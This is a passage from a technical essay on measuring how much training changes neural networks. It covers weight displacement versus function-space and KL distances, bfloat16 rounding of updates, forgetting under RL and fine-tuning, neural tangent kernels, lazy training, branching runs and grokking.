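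Overfitting may well have contributed to damage of this kind, but it cannot fully explain it, because Hoy and colleagues' random directions involved no training examples and still lowered held-out scores. Ba and colleagues show that a model can move much farther than it does under GRPO and keep most of its abilities, but they also warn that ES may preserve these abilities inconsistently across tasks and repeated updates.

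To find out which changes mattered, Ba and colleagues reset every weight that had changed by less than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.0015, this undid 78% to 93% of the changes, depending on the model, and accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable. Most of the individual changes were therefore unnecessary, but the remaining changes made up most of the distance. In the smallest model trained on grade-school problems, resetting 92% of the changed weights reduced the distance by only 36%.

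In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments on a small image classifier, KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting much better than measures of weight change did. Abdi and colleagues found KL divergence less reliable for comparing ES with GRPO. KL divergence rose as the ES model forgot, but under GRPO it had no clear relation to accuracy on the old task.

### Sparse updates and number formats

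Abdi and colleagues also blamed the density of ES updates. About 95% of the weights changed by less than one millionth under GRPO, while ES changed most weights by more than that. Hoy and colleagues found a similar contrast after training on Countdown, where 88% of the GRPO changes were smaller than 0.00001, compared with 3.8% of the ES changes.

Counting the changes below a fixed threshold partly measures their size again. If the ES changes follow a normal distribution, dividing them all by 87 would put nearly half below the threshold without changing the pattern of the update. A difference in size alone would not raise the share to 88%, so GRPO's changes were also more unevenly distributed.

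In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee and colleagues compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only 5–30% of the weights had changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, had changed 85–94%. They then repeated two reinforcement learning runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. Every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value after the first run.

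Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that updates are sparse because the model trains on responses it already considers likely, so it needs little change. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity in their own experiments to training in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use to save memory. When they repeated the training in the more precise float32 format, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical.

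Bfloat16 numbers keep two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.00006. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most weights in a model with eight billion weights lie between 0.001 and 0.1 in size, and that most single updates are between 10^−7 and 10^−6. At 10^−6 per step, a weight of 0.02 would have to move in the same direction for about 60 steps before its rounded value changed.

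*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) confirmed that rounding hides real updates. At each step, about 99% of the weights had nonzero gradients, yet about 99% did not change after rounding. Like many training systems, the one in the paper kept a precise float32 master copy of the weights and rounded it to bfloat16 to compute outputs. Small updates accumulated in the master copy until they were large enough to change a rounded value.

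*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted a weight as unchanged only if its bfloat16 value was exactly the same after training. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can miss real changes, because bfloat16 numbers near 0.001 are closer together than that. By the exact test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. The sparsity of the changes largely disappeared at a higher learning rate, as rounding would predict, though rounding may not fully explain where the changes occur.

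But Zhu and colleagues also compared five reinforcement learning runs from the same model and found that they changed many of the same weights, despite using different data and algorithms. Of the weights that either of two runs changed in one layer, both runs changed about 58%, compared with about 43% expected by chance. They argue that the pretrained model steers updates toward particular places and that rounding only makes this pattern look sparse. Some of the overlap could still come from rounding, because small weights need smaller updates to change visibly, and all five runs started with the same small weights.

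Measured displacement can therefore depend on which copy of the weights researchers use. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, GRPO's displacement of 1.00 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.000016 per weight, which is much too small to change a bfloat16 weight of 0.02. For ES, the change is about 0.0014, more than ten times the spacing between bfloat16 numbers near 0.02. Rounding could so hide much of GRPO's movement but very little of the drift under ES.

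Movement hidden by bfloat16 rounding can matter a lot. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. One step with a learning rate of 10^−6 raised accuracy on 64 puzzles from 17% to 84% when the model ran in float32, while the bfloat16 copy stayed at 19% for three steps. If every weight moved by the full learning rate, as in Adam's first step, the float32 step had a displacement of only about 0.04.

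## Measuring distance between functions

A tiny displacement can come with a large change in behaviour, as in Gao and Gao's logic-puzzle experiment. A more direct way to measure how much training changed a network is to run it on the same inputs before and after and compare the outputs. The average difference is the function-space distance. It is zero for any two copies of a network that differ only by a symmetry, so it meets Karasan's requirement for measures of a model's function. Grosse (2022) also turns to function space in *Lecture 3* of a course on neural network training, because Euclidean distance between the weights of complicated nonlinear functions "isn't very meaningful".

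### Average squared difference

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, defined the distance between two functions f and g as

d(f, g) = √(average of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖²),

where the average runs over inputs x from a chosen distribution, usually the one that supplies the training data. A random sample of inputs gives an estimate. For their image classifiers, a few hundred images were generally enough to get within a few percent.

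In the two-weight model, training changed the output on (3, 4) by 2.5 and left the output on (4, −3) unchanged. The function-space distance is therefore 2.5 if (3, 4) is the only input, 0 if (4, −3) is the only input, and √(2.5²/2), or about 1.77, if both are equally common. Because the distance depends on the data, *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (2023) writes it as a function of the two weight settings and the data distribution.

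For some inputs, the function-space distance in this model equals the displacement. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then a weight change (Δw₁, Δw₂) changes the output by an amount whose mean square is Δw₁² + Δw₂². Both distances are then 0.5. They agree because weight changes of the same length have the same root-mean-square effect on the output, whatever their direction. In a ReLU network, no choice of inputs makes the two distances agree for every weight change, because rescaling a unit moves the weights without changing any output.

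### KL divergence

Many networks output probabilities, and researchers then often use KL divergence. If one network gives each possible output y the probability p(y) and another gives it q(y), then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

Grosse (2021), in *Chapter 3* of the notes for an earlier run of the course, explains KL divergence as the number of bits wasted by encoding data from p with a code designed for q. Base-2 logarithms give the divergence in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. To compare networks, researchers average it over a set of inputs.

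KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose training raises a network's probability for "yes" from 50% to 90%. Then KL(old‖new) is 0.51 nats, while KL(new‖old) is 0.37 nats.

KL divergence is much more sensitive than squared difference to outputs that become very rare. If the probability of "yes" falls from 50% to 49%, the squared change is 0.0001 and KL(old‖new) is 0.0002 nats. If it falls from 1% to 0.0001%, the squared change is again about 0.0001, but the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, roughly 400 times larger than in the first case.

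### The Fisher matrix

For small changes, a simple formula connects KL divergence to the weights. Let p_θ(y) be the probability that a network with weights θ gives to output y on some input, and let δ be a small change in the weights. By definition, KL(p_θ‖p_θ₊δ) is the average of log p_θ(y) − log p_θ₊δ(y) over outputs drawn from p_θ. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

log p_θ₊δ(y) ≈ log p_θ(y) + s·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

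where s is the gradient of log p_θ(y) with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of its second derivatives.

The gradient s equals ∇p_θ(y)/p_θ(y), so its average is

Σ p_θ(y) · ∇p_θ(y)/p_θ(y) = ∇ Σ p_θ(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The first-order term therefore disappears. Differentiating s once more gives H = ∇²p_θ(y)/p_θ(y) − ssᵀ. The first part of H averages to zero for the same reason, which leaves

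KL(p_θ‖p_θ₊δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = average of ssᵀ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which for a set of inputs is also averaged over them. Grosse (2013), in *Fisher information*, points out that KL(p_θ₊δ‖p_θ) has the same second-order approximation, so the order of the distributions hardly matters for small changes.

δᵀFδ is the average of (s·δ)², which is approximately the mean squared change in the log-probability of an output. If F were the identity matrix, KL divergence would be half the squared displacement. In a real network, some directions affect the outputs far more than others. A direction along a symmetry has no effect, so δᵀFδ is zero when δ points in that direction.

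A model with a single weight w shows how much F can vary. Suppose it answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), as in logistic regression with an input of 1. Then s is 1 − p when the answer is "yes" and −p when it is "no", so F = p(1 − p).

| Change in w | Probability of "yes" | KL(old‖new), nats | Fisher approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% to 73% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 10 to 11 | 99.9955% to 99.9983% | 0.000017 | 0.000023 |
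| 10 to 0 | 99.9955% to 50% | 0.69 | 0.0023 |

Moving the weight w from 0 to 1 covers the same distance as moving it from 10 to 11, but the KL divergence is about 7,000 times larger for the move from 0 to 1. At w = 10 the model already assigns nearly all the probability to one answer, so increasing w barely changes its predictions. Similarly, the weights of a classifier that fits its training data can keep growing with very little effect on its predictions.

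The approximation can fail badly over longer distances. For the move from w = 10 to w = 0, the estimate is about 300 times too small, because the formula uses only the value of F at the start, where F is tiny, and F grows as w approaches 0.

The distance between functions also depends on which output we compare. If we compare w, the model's output before it is converted to a probability, then a move from 0 to 1 counts as the same change as a move from 10 to 11.

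### Function change and weight change during training

Benjamin and colleagues used their distance to test whether changes in weights are a good guide to changes in function. They trained a convolutional network with batch normalization and weight decay on CIFAR-10 and compared its output probabilities at different points in training. They measured both weight distance and function distance between successive updates, between successive passes through the data, and from initialization.

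Early in training, a given change in the weights came with a large change in the function. The ratio of function change to weight change then fell, and leveled off after about 60 passes, around the time the test error stopped improving. Both the weights and the function were still changing at that point. One possible reason for the fall, as in the logistic example, is that a confident network needs larger weight changes to alter its probabilities by the same amount.

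Function-space distance clearly increased with distance from initialization, but the relationship changed as training went on. For most of training, passes through the data that moved the weights farther tended to change the function less.

Batch normalization and weight decay affect these results, as expected from their effects on the length and rotation of scale-invariant weights. When Benjamin and colleagues removed both, the trends differed in detail, but the ratio still changed considerably during training. Displacement can thus help rank moments of one run by how far the function has moved from its start, but equal displacements early and late in the run do not mean equal changes in function.

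They also trained one network from three random initializations on 5,000 of the images. The three runs started far apart in weight space and moved farther apart. In function space, they started at nearly the same point, because randomly initialized networks gave similar outputs on average. The runs then followed almost the same path through the first stage of training before separating.

Benjamin and colleagues also reasoned that if networks generalize because training stays local in weight space, then limiting how much the function changes at each step should help further. They tested this by penalizing changes in the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, the penalty did not improve the final result at the same learning rate. On a recurrent network that read images of digits one pixel at a time, it beat plain stochastic gradient descent but not Adam. These results only weakly support the idea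 that staying close in function space helps. In a small digit classifier trained with the penalty, the function eventually almost stopped changing while the weights continued to drift.

Language models show a similar drift without any such penalty. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) studied saved copies of Pythia, a family of models whose developers published weights from throughout pretraining. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance in weight space grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. KL divergence on a fixed set of 10,000 texts grew more slowly, in proportion to the number of steps raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.33, depending on model size. Ten times as many steps therefore multiplied the squared weight distance by roughly ten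 but the KL divergence by only 1.4 to 2.1.

Kishino and colleagues suggest that this happens because many weight settings represent the same function, such as settings that differ only in the order of their units. Reordering is unlikely to be the direct cause, since a run cannot drift gradually from one ordering to another. Drift in directions where the Fisher matrix is close to zero would have the same effect, even without an exact symmetry.

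Their measurements also give a sense of what counts as a large KL divergence. The values are in bits per byte of text:

| Models compared | Typical KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Pythia copies 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
| Pythia copies 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.05–0.1 |
| Pythia models with different random seeds | About 0.1 |
| Base models and their fine-tuned versions | 0.40 |
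| Random pairs of models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of models of any type | 2.2 |

The typical divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base was about four times larger than between two Pythia models with different seeds. Distance in weight space would suggest the opposite, because the two Pythia models start from unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and usually stays near them. The ratio is only a rough guide, since the two figures come from different sets of models.

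### Similar paths from many different networks

If training searched widely through the space of functions, networks with different designs, optimizers and initializations might be expected to take very different routes. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, tested this on a large scale. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, which varied in:

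- architecture, including fully connected networks, several convolutional designs and a vision transformer;
- optimizer, learning rate and batch size;
- weight decay and data augmentation;
- random initialization, with ten seeds.

They saved each network at about 70 points in training, which gave 151,407 models after they removed failed runs.

They described each model by its predictions on all 50,000 training images. With ten classes, nine probabilities per image determine the tenth, so a model is a point in a prediction space of 450,000 dimensions. This puts networks of any size or design in the same space, which is impossible with weights.

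The paper compares two models using the Bhattacharyya distance. For one image, this is −log Σ √(p(c)q(c)), where p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities that the two models give to class c. The distance between the models is the average over images. A model that gives every class a probability of 10% ("ignorance" in the paper) is 1.15 away from one that gives the correct class 100% ("truth").

They then used a method related to principal component analysis to look for a few dimensions that could reproduce the distances between all the models. They scored the result by explained stress, which is 100% if the dimensions reproduce the distances perfectly.

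| Predictions compared | Top 3 dimensions | Top 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 84% | 96% |

The ImageNet figures come from a smaller experiment with 792 models and three architectures.

Networks began near ignorance, and those that trained well ended near truth. They took similar curved paths, none of them close to the shortest one. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimizer and batch size, while different random initializations led to very similar paths. At equal progress toward truth, the convolutional networks formed a cluster only about 0.1 across. A large residual network took much the same path as a small one but made more progress per step.

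A shared start and goal could make any set of paths look similar, so Mao and colleagues also started networks from very different places in prediction space, for example by first training them to fit random labels. Once these networks began training on the correct labels, their paths soon merged with the others. Some ordinary runs also left the common path, but of the networks that left it while their error rate was still 90%, over half eventually fitted all the training images.

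The similarity may arise because networks of all kinds fit the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last, as the researchers suggest. They could reproduce the distances between models about as well with coordinates built from four points: ignorance, truth, and averages of the models at an early and a late stage. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the small number of dimensions to the task rather than to the networks being inflexible. It supports this with an analysis of linear models, whose training paths resemble those of deep networks.

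Mao and colleagues found no comparable pattern in weight space, where runs of one configuration from different initializations do not share a few dimensions. The fraction of variation that the top few dimensions explain falls in proportion to the number of initializations. A set of runs can therefore spread across weight space in unrelated directions while their predictions change in nearly the same way.

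A successful run moves far in prediction space, covering most of the distance from ignorance to truth. But the runs together visit only a small part of that space, and Mao and colleagues suggest that typical training may explore far fewer functions than the networks could represent. The networks that were first trained on random labels reached very different predictions while fitting them, so gradient descent can reach at least some of the other functions, and where a run goes depends a lot on the training data.

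Language models follow a less uniform course. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between Pythia models of the same size trained from different seeds, and found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, the models all give nearly equal probability to every token (a word or part of a word), and their similarity hardly changes.
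2. From about step 16 to step 256, they quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
3. From about step 256 to step 2,000, they become less alike as they start to use the context.
4. After that, they slowly become more alike again.

Each model's predictions of real text improved throughout training, even while the models were moving apart. The larger models converged faster in the last phase. The smallest, with tens of millions of weights, hardly converged and ended about as different as they had been at the start. On rare tokens, the models ended further apart than they began. Different seeds can therefore lead to similar predictions for common tokens but different predictions for rare ones, and averaging over all text would partly hide this.

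### Predicting what fine-tuning will damage

A distance is more useful if it predicts something else about the trained model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well various measures of change predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can bring a model to the same accuracy on a new task but damage its older abilities to different degrees, so the researchers looked for one quantity that could explain the damage under both.

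The researchers built a small task on which they could train a network to completion many times. A three-layer network first learned to classify images of handwritten digits as even or odd, together with images of clothing. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so many output distributions could achieve perfect accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning trained the network toward one arbitrary distribution of correct labels, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label.

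For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve to the forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) on the new task (forward KL) | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖old) on the new task (reverse KL) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| L2 change in internal activations | 0.55 |
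| Spectral norm of weight change | 0.58 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 weight change | 0.58 |
| L1 weight change | 0.34 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and the L1 weight change is the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights. The table does not include plain Euclidean distance, so the experiment does not directly test displacement.

Comparing outputs instead of weights did not always predict forgetting well. The L2 distance between outputs, which is close to Benjamin and colleagues' measure, did no better than the spectral norm of the weight change. The Fisher-weighted measure did far worse than KL divergence, even though the two agree for small changes. Fine-tuning may have moved the weights too far for that agreement to hold. Shenfeld and colleagues also used different inputs for the two measures, calculating the Fisher matrix on the old task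 and the KL divergence on the new one.

They supported the result with an intervention. They found the label distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original network among all those with perfect accuracy on the digits, and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot less than those trained by reinforcement learning. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning reduced forgetting for some other reason and merely happened to have lower KL divergence.

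In their experiments on language models, a quadratic fit between KL divergence and forgetting had an R² of 0.71. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a looser connection. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer general knowledge questions and solve arithmetic puzzles, and estimated each KL divergence from 100 examples. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. The square of that correlation, for comparison with an R², is only 0.27.

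As in Shenfeld and colleagues' work, reinforcement learning usually led to both a smaller divergence and less forgetting. But this pattern did not hold for two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. After training on general knowledge, a small Qwen model lost 14.0 percentage points on other tasks with a divergence of 3.0 when it learned from its own earlier answers, but only 11.9 points with a divergence of 9.2 when it learned from another model's answers. Comparisons between tasks can be even more misleading. Reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzles gave a small Llama model a divergence of 70.6, but its accuracy on other tasks rose slightly.

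Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers do not yet fully understand the relationship. KL divergence on a new task seems most informative for comparing training methods on the same task. It can also rank methods differently from displacement, as it did for ES and GRPO after Hoy and colleagues' Countdown training.

### Differences that a function-space distance can miss

A function-space distance compares two functions only on the inputs that researchers choose. In the two-weight model, the solutions (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.1, 0.95) both output 3.5 on (3, 4), so the distance between them on that input is zero. On (4, −3), they output 0.5 and −3.25.

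Two different functions can agree even on a large collection of realistic inputs. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) tested whether a digit classifier's outputs on a set of inputs are enough to determine its weights locally, apart from symmetries. Outputs on random noise images were enough, but outputs on images of digits were not. Some changes to the weights would therefore leave the outputs on the digit images the same but alter the function on other inputs.

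Averages can also hide rare but important differences. Suppose two networks have identical outputs except on one input in 10,000, where they differ by 1. Their function-space distance is 0.01. About 95% of random samples of 500 inputs would contain no such case, so the estimated distance would be zero. The few hundred images that sufficed for Benjamin and colleagues can therefore be used to estimate a typical difference, but they are too few to reliably find a rare one.

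Kishino and colleagues found that different random samples of texts from the same collection gave very similar KL values, but they did not test texts from other domains. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, a model's divergence from its earlier version varied greatly from task to task, so a single divergence value can be a poor guide to behaviour on other kinds of input.

Even two networks with equal outputs on every possible input can work differently inside. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of a number x as

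max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

with one unit for positive inputs and another for negative ones. A network with a skip connection can instead compute

x + 2 max(0, −x),

which needs only a unit for negative inputs. Both output 2 when x is −2. If we switch off the unit for negative inputs, the network with two units outputs 0 and the one with the skip connection outputs −2. Training that turned one of these networks into the other would have a function-space distance of zero, although it had replaced the way the network reaches its answer.

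## Kernel measures and whether features changed

The two networks that compute the absolute value of x have a function-space distance of zero, but further training would affect them differently. A gradient step on the input 1 can change the output of the network with two units but not the output of the network with the skip connection, because its only unit is off for positive inputs and the skip connection has no weights to train. The neural tangent kernel measures this kind of difference with a table of how strongly a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. Researchers often treat a change in the kernel as evidence that training changed the network's features.

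### The neural tangent kernel

Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of a network's output on x with respect to the weights. If the loss is half the squared error, a gradient step on an input x′ with target y′ changes the weights by η(y′ − f(x′))∇f(x′). To a first approximation, the output on another input x then changes by

η(y′ − f(x′)) K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel. In the two-weight model, the gradient is the input, so K(x, x′) = x·x′. The kernel between (3, 4) and itself is 25, so the first training step raised the output by 0.02 × 2.5 × 25 = 1.25. Training on (3, 4) or (4, −3) did not change the output on the other because the kernel between them is zero.

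With n training examples, the kernel values form an n by n matrix K. If u is the list of the network's outputs on these examples and y the list of targets, then under gradient flow

du/dt = K(y − u).

In most networks, K changes as the weights move. If it stays fixed, this is a linear equation with an exact solution. Some patterns of error across the examples are eigenvectors of K, which means that K only multiplies them by a number. Each of these patterns shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to its number. If K is invertible, training ends at the function

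f_end(x) = f_start(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − u_start),

where k(x) lists the kernel between x and each training example. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler derived this formula for infinitely wide networks in 2018. In the two-weight model, it gives the final output on the input (1, 0) as 0.2 + (3/25) × 2.5 = 0.5, which agrees with the final weights (0.5, 0.5).

Training with a fixed kernel is therefore a linear method, called kernel regression. It adds a linear combination of the n fixed functions K(x, xᵢ) to the initial function, and the data determine only the n coefficients. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) points out that the weights move only within the space spanned by the n initial gradients. With 1,000 examples and a million weights, they can move in at most 1,000 of the million dimensions.

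With a fixed kernel and squared error, the formula determines before the first step which exact fit training will reach. Wentworth pictures gradient descent as picking one of many exact fits near the initialization, in effect at random. Many may exist there, but in this case any randomness in which one training reaches comes from the initial weights.

### Chizat, Oyallon and Bach's criterion

The kernel stays nearly fixed if the model's derivative does. Chizat and colleagues derived a condition for this by comparing two effects of a single gradient step. Let f(w) be the list of the model's outputs, Df its derivative with respect to the weights, D²f its second derivative, and L the loss. A step moves the weights by η‖∇L‖. The loss then falls by a fraction of about

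η‖∇L‖²/L,

and the derivative changes by a fraction of at most about

η‖∇L‖ · ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖.

Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially while the derivative barely changes, so the first fraction has to be much larger than the second:

‖∇L‖/L ≫ ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖.

If L is half the squared error, ‖∇L‖ is roughly ‖Df‖ · ‖f − y‖. Leaving out a factor of 2, the condition becomes

κ = ‖f − y‖ · ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖² ≪ 1,

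with every quantity evaluated at the initialization. κ is small if the targets are close to the initial outputs, or if the model responds strongly to its weights but curves little. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model can also train lazily when κ is large.

Multiplying the model's output by a scale α multiplies Df and D²f by α, which divides ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖² by α. If the output starts at zero, the initial error does not depend on α, so κ shrinks as 1/α.

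Chizat and colleagues also proved bounds for models whose output starts at zero. They divide the loss by α² so that a larger α does not speed up training. Over any fixed training time, the weights then move a distance of at most order 1/α. They differ from the weights of the model's linear approximation by at most order 1/α², and the two models' outputs differ by at most order 1/α. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Jacot and colleagues, 2019) gives a short argument for the first bound. To fit the data, the output must change by order 1. This change is about α∇f·Δw, and ∇f does not depend on α, so Δw must be of order 1/α.

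For some losses, including squared error, the displacement bound holds however long training lasts, provided the model has enough freedom near its initialization to fit any targets. Without that freedom, lazy training can settle at a local minimum close to the start even if weights farther away have a lower loss, as Chizat and colleagues saw in an experiment. The small displacement then coincides with a search that missed better solutions.

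### A model with one weight

The effect of scale is easy to see in a model with a single weight w, one input and the output

f(w) = α(w² − 1).

The weight starts at 1, so the output starts at 0 for any scale α. If the target is 1, training ends at w = √(1 + 1/α). The derivative of the output with respect to the weight is 2αw, so it changes by the same fraction as the weight. Here κ is 1/(2α).

| Scale α | Displacement | Change in derivative | κ | Change in output |
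|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.05 | 905% | 50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 41% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 1 |

The linear approximation at the start is 2α(w − 1), which reaches the target at w = 1 + 1/(2α). At scale 1, the real model's output at that weight is 1.25, so the approximation is 25% off. At scale 100, the output is 1.0025.

The output changes by exactly 1 in every row, so a lazy network's function can change a great deal. Lazy training keeps the derivative nearly constant, which limits the functions that training can reach but not how far the outputs can move. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites evidence that fine-tuning of language models is close to linear. If so, a fine-tuned model can behave very differently from the original while still relying mostly on features from pretraining.

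### Kernel distance

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how much the kernel changes in ordinary training. If K and K′ are the kernel matrices of two networks on the same inputs, their kernel distance is

S = 1 − Tr(KK′ᵀ)/(‖K‖_F ‖K′‖_F).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as vectors. The distance is 0 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other and 1 if they are orthogonal.

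Kernel distance ignores the kernel's overall size, so it can miss changes that matter for Chizat and colleagues' criterion. The one-weight model has one input, so its kernel is a single positive number. The kernel distance is therefore always 0, even at scale 1, where the derivative changes by 41%.

Kernel distance can detect differences that function-space distance misses. The two absolute-value networks compute the same function, but their kernel distance on the inputs 1 and −1 is 0.29. In the network with two units, each input has a kernel value of 2 with itself. In the network with the skip connection, these values are 0 for the input 1 and 5 for the input −1. The kernel value between the two inputs is zero in both networks.

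Kernel distance is still affected by some symmetries. If we multiply the incoming weight of one unit in the two-unit network by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, that unit's kernel value rises from 2 to about 100. The kernel distance between the original and the rescaled copy is 0.28, almost as large as the distance to the network with the skip connection. Reordering units has no effect, because the kernel is a sum over all the weights. So kernel distance is safer for following one run than for comparing networks whose units may have different scales.

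### How fast the kernel changes

Fort and colleagues trained ResNet20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They tracked the kernel's velocity, which is the kernel distance between two nearby moments in training divided by the time between them. The velocity started high, fell sharply within two or three passes through the data, and then settled at a low value above zero. It did the same when they kept the learning rate constant, so cuts in the learning rate do not explain the slowdown.

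They also tested whether the early changes in the kernel were useful. They trained the network normally for a while, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training. Approximations taken after three or four passes made at most a third as many errors as the one taken at initialization. Those taken after 30 to 90 passes did about as well as a network trained normally for all 200. The first few passes of normal training therefore achieved something that the linear approximation at initialization could not, which counts against applying Wentworth's linear picture to the whole run, at least for networks like these.

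Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, found that the kernel keeps changing after the first few passes, so training does not become fully lazy, but the changes stay within a narrow region. They chose reference points between steps 2,000 and 8,000 and measured how far later kernels were from each. This distance first rose and then stayed nearly constant. A steady kernel velocity therefore doesn't mean that the kernel keeps getting farther from where it was, just as a long path through weight space can have a small displacement.

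The later changes still improved the network. In runs of 10,000 steps, when training switched to a linear approximation after step 2,000, later switches generally gave better test accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also report a counterexample in which the kernel kept changing throughout training, with no clear division into two phases.

### Branching runs

Another way to find out when training settles on a solution is to split a run. Fort and colleagues trained a parent network for some time, copied it, and trained each copy with different random batches. They then measured the barrier on the straight line between the trained copies.

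Copies made at the start of training ended with a large barrier between them. The barrier was close to zero for copies made after two to five passes, so these copies ended linearly connected. The barrier and the kernel's velocity fell together. Fort and colleagues suggest that early training is chaotic, and that random differences between batches at that stage determine which low-loss region the network ends up in.

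Linearly connected copies were still not identical. Fort and colleagues found that copies from the same region gave different labels to a non-negligible share of test images, though they disagreed less than copies from different regions. The later they split the run, the closer the two copies stayed. Training narrows the range of reachable functions quickly at first and then more gradually.

The copies in this experiment received different batches for the rest of training, so the result does not show how small a difference can separate them. *The Butterfly Effect* tests this by giving both copies identical batches and changing one copy's weights once. At initialization, changing a single weight produced a barrier between the trained networks. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about 10% of the size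 of the initial weights, still produced a barrier.

The networks' internal representations of images had also diverged, and the difference grew with the barrier. Wider, shallower networks were more stable, and the paper speculates that this is because they train more like their linear approximations. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training also improved stability. Combining this with a wider, shallower network did not remove the barriers that followed a change at initialization.

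Training can therefore reach many distinct solutions from almost the same starting point, but each run reaches only one, and its displacement gives no information about the others. The distance between the two trained copies predicted the barrier well in the image classifiers but had little or no correlation with it in fine-tuned language models.

Pretraining does not always make later training more stable either. On some language tasks, copies of the language model BERT separated more when fine-tuned from a checkpoint with 2 million pretraining steps than from one with 20,000 or 200,000.

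### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but only much later starts to do well on new data. Kumar and colleagues explain this as a transition from lazy training to feature learning. The network first fits the training data using its initial features, and changes those features only later. Other researchers had earlier attributed the delay to weight decay, which gradually reduces the norm of the weights until the network reaches a solution that generalizes.

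Their main example is a network with one hidden layer that learns the target ½(β·x)², which depends on only one direction β in the D-dimensional input space. Each hidden unit computes h + (ε/2)h² from its weighted sum h, and α scales the network's output. If the kernel stays fixed at its initial value, the network learns linear functions more easily than quadratic ones, so it needs about D²/(2ε) examples to generalize. For D = 100 and ε = 0.5, that is 10,000. A network that turns its units toward β needs far fewer. With an intermediate number of examples, a network can fit the training data lazily but can generalize only after its units have turned.

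The network showed grokking without weight decay, and the norm of its weights increased during training. Another network that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, did the same, so a falling norm cannot explain grokking in general. A larger α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. Kumar and colleagues argue that earlier studies linked grokking to a large initial norm because large initial weights also make training lazy. Scaling the output has the same effect without changing the initial weights.

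The weight norm can still matter. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training as a fast phase that reaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift toward the feature-learning solution. In its account, weight decay can trigger or speed up this transition, which tends to come later and less sharply without it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between the norm and grokking as widely observed but the norm's causal role as unclear. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) attributes grokking to poor initialization, which researchers can avoid by making the initial weights smaller or the targets larger.

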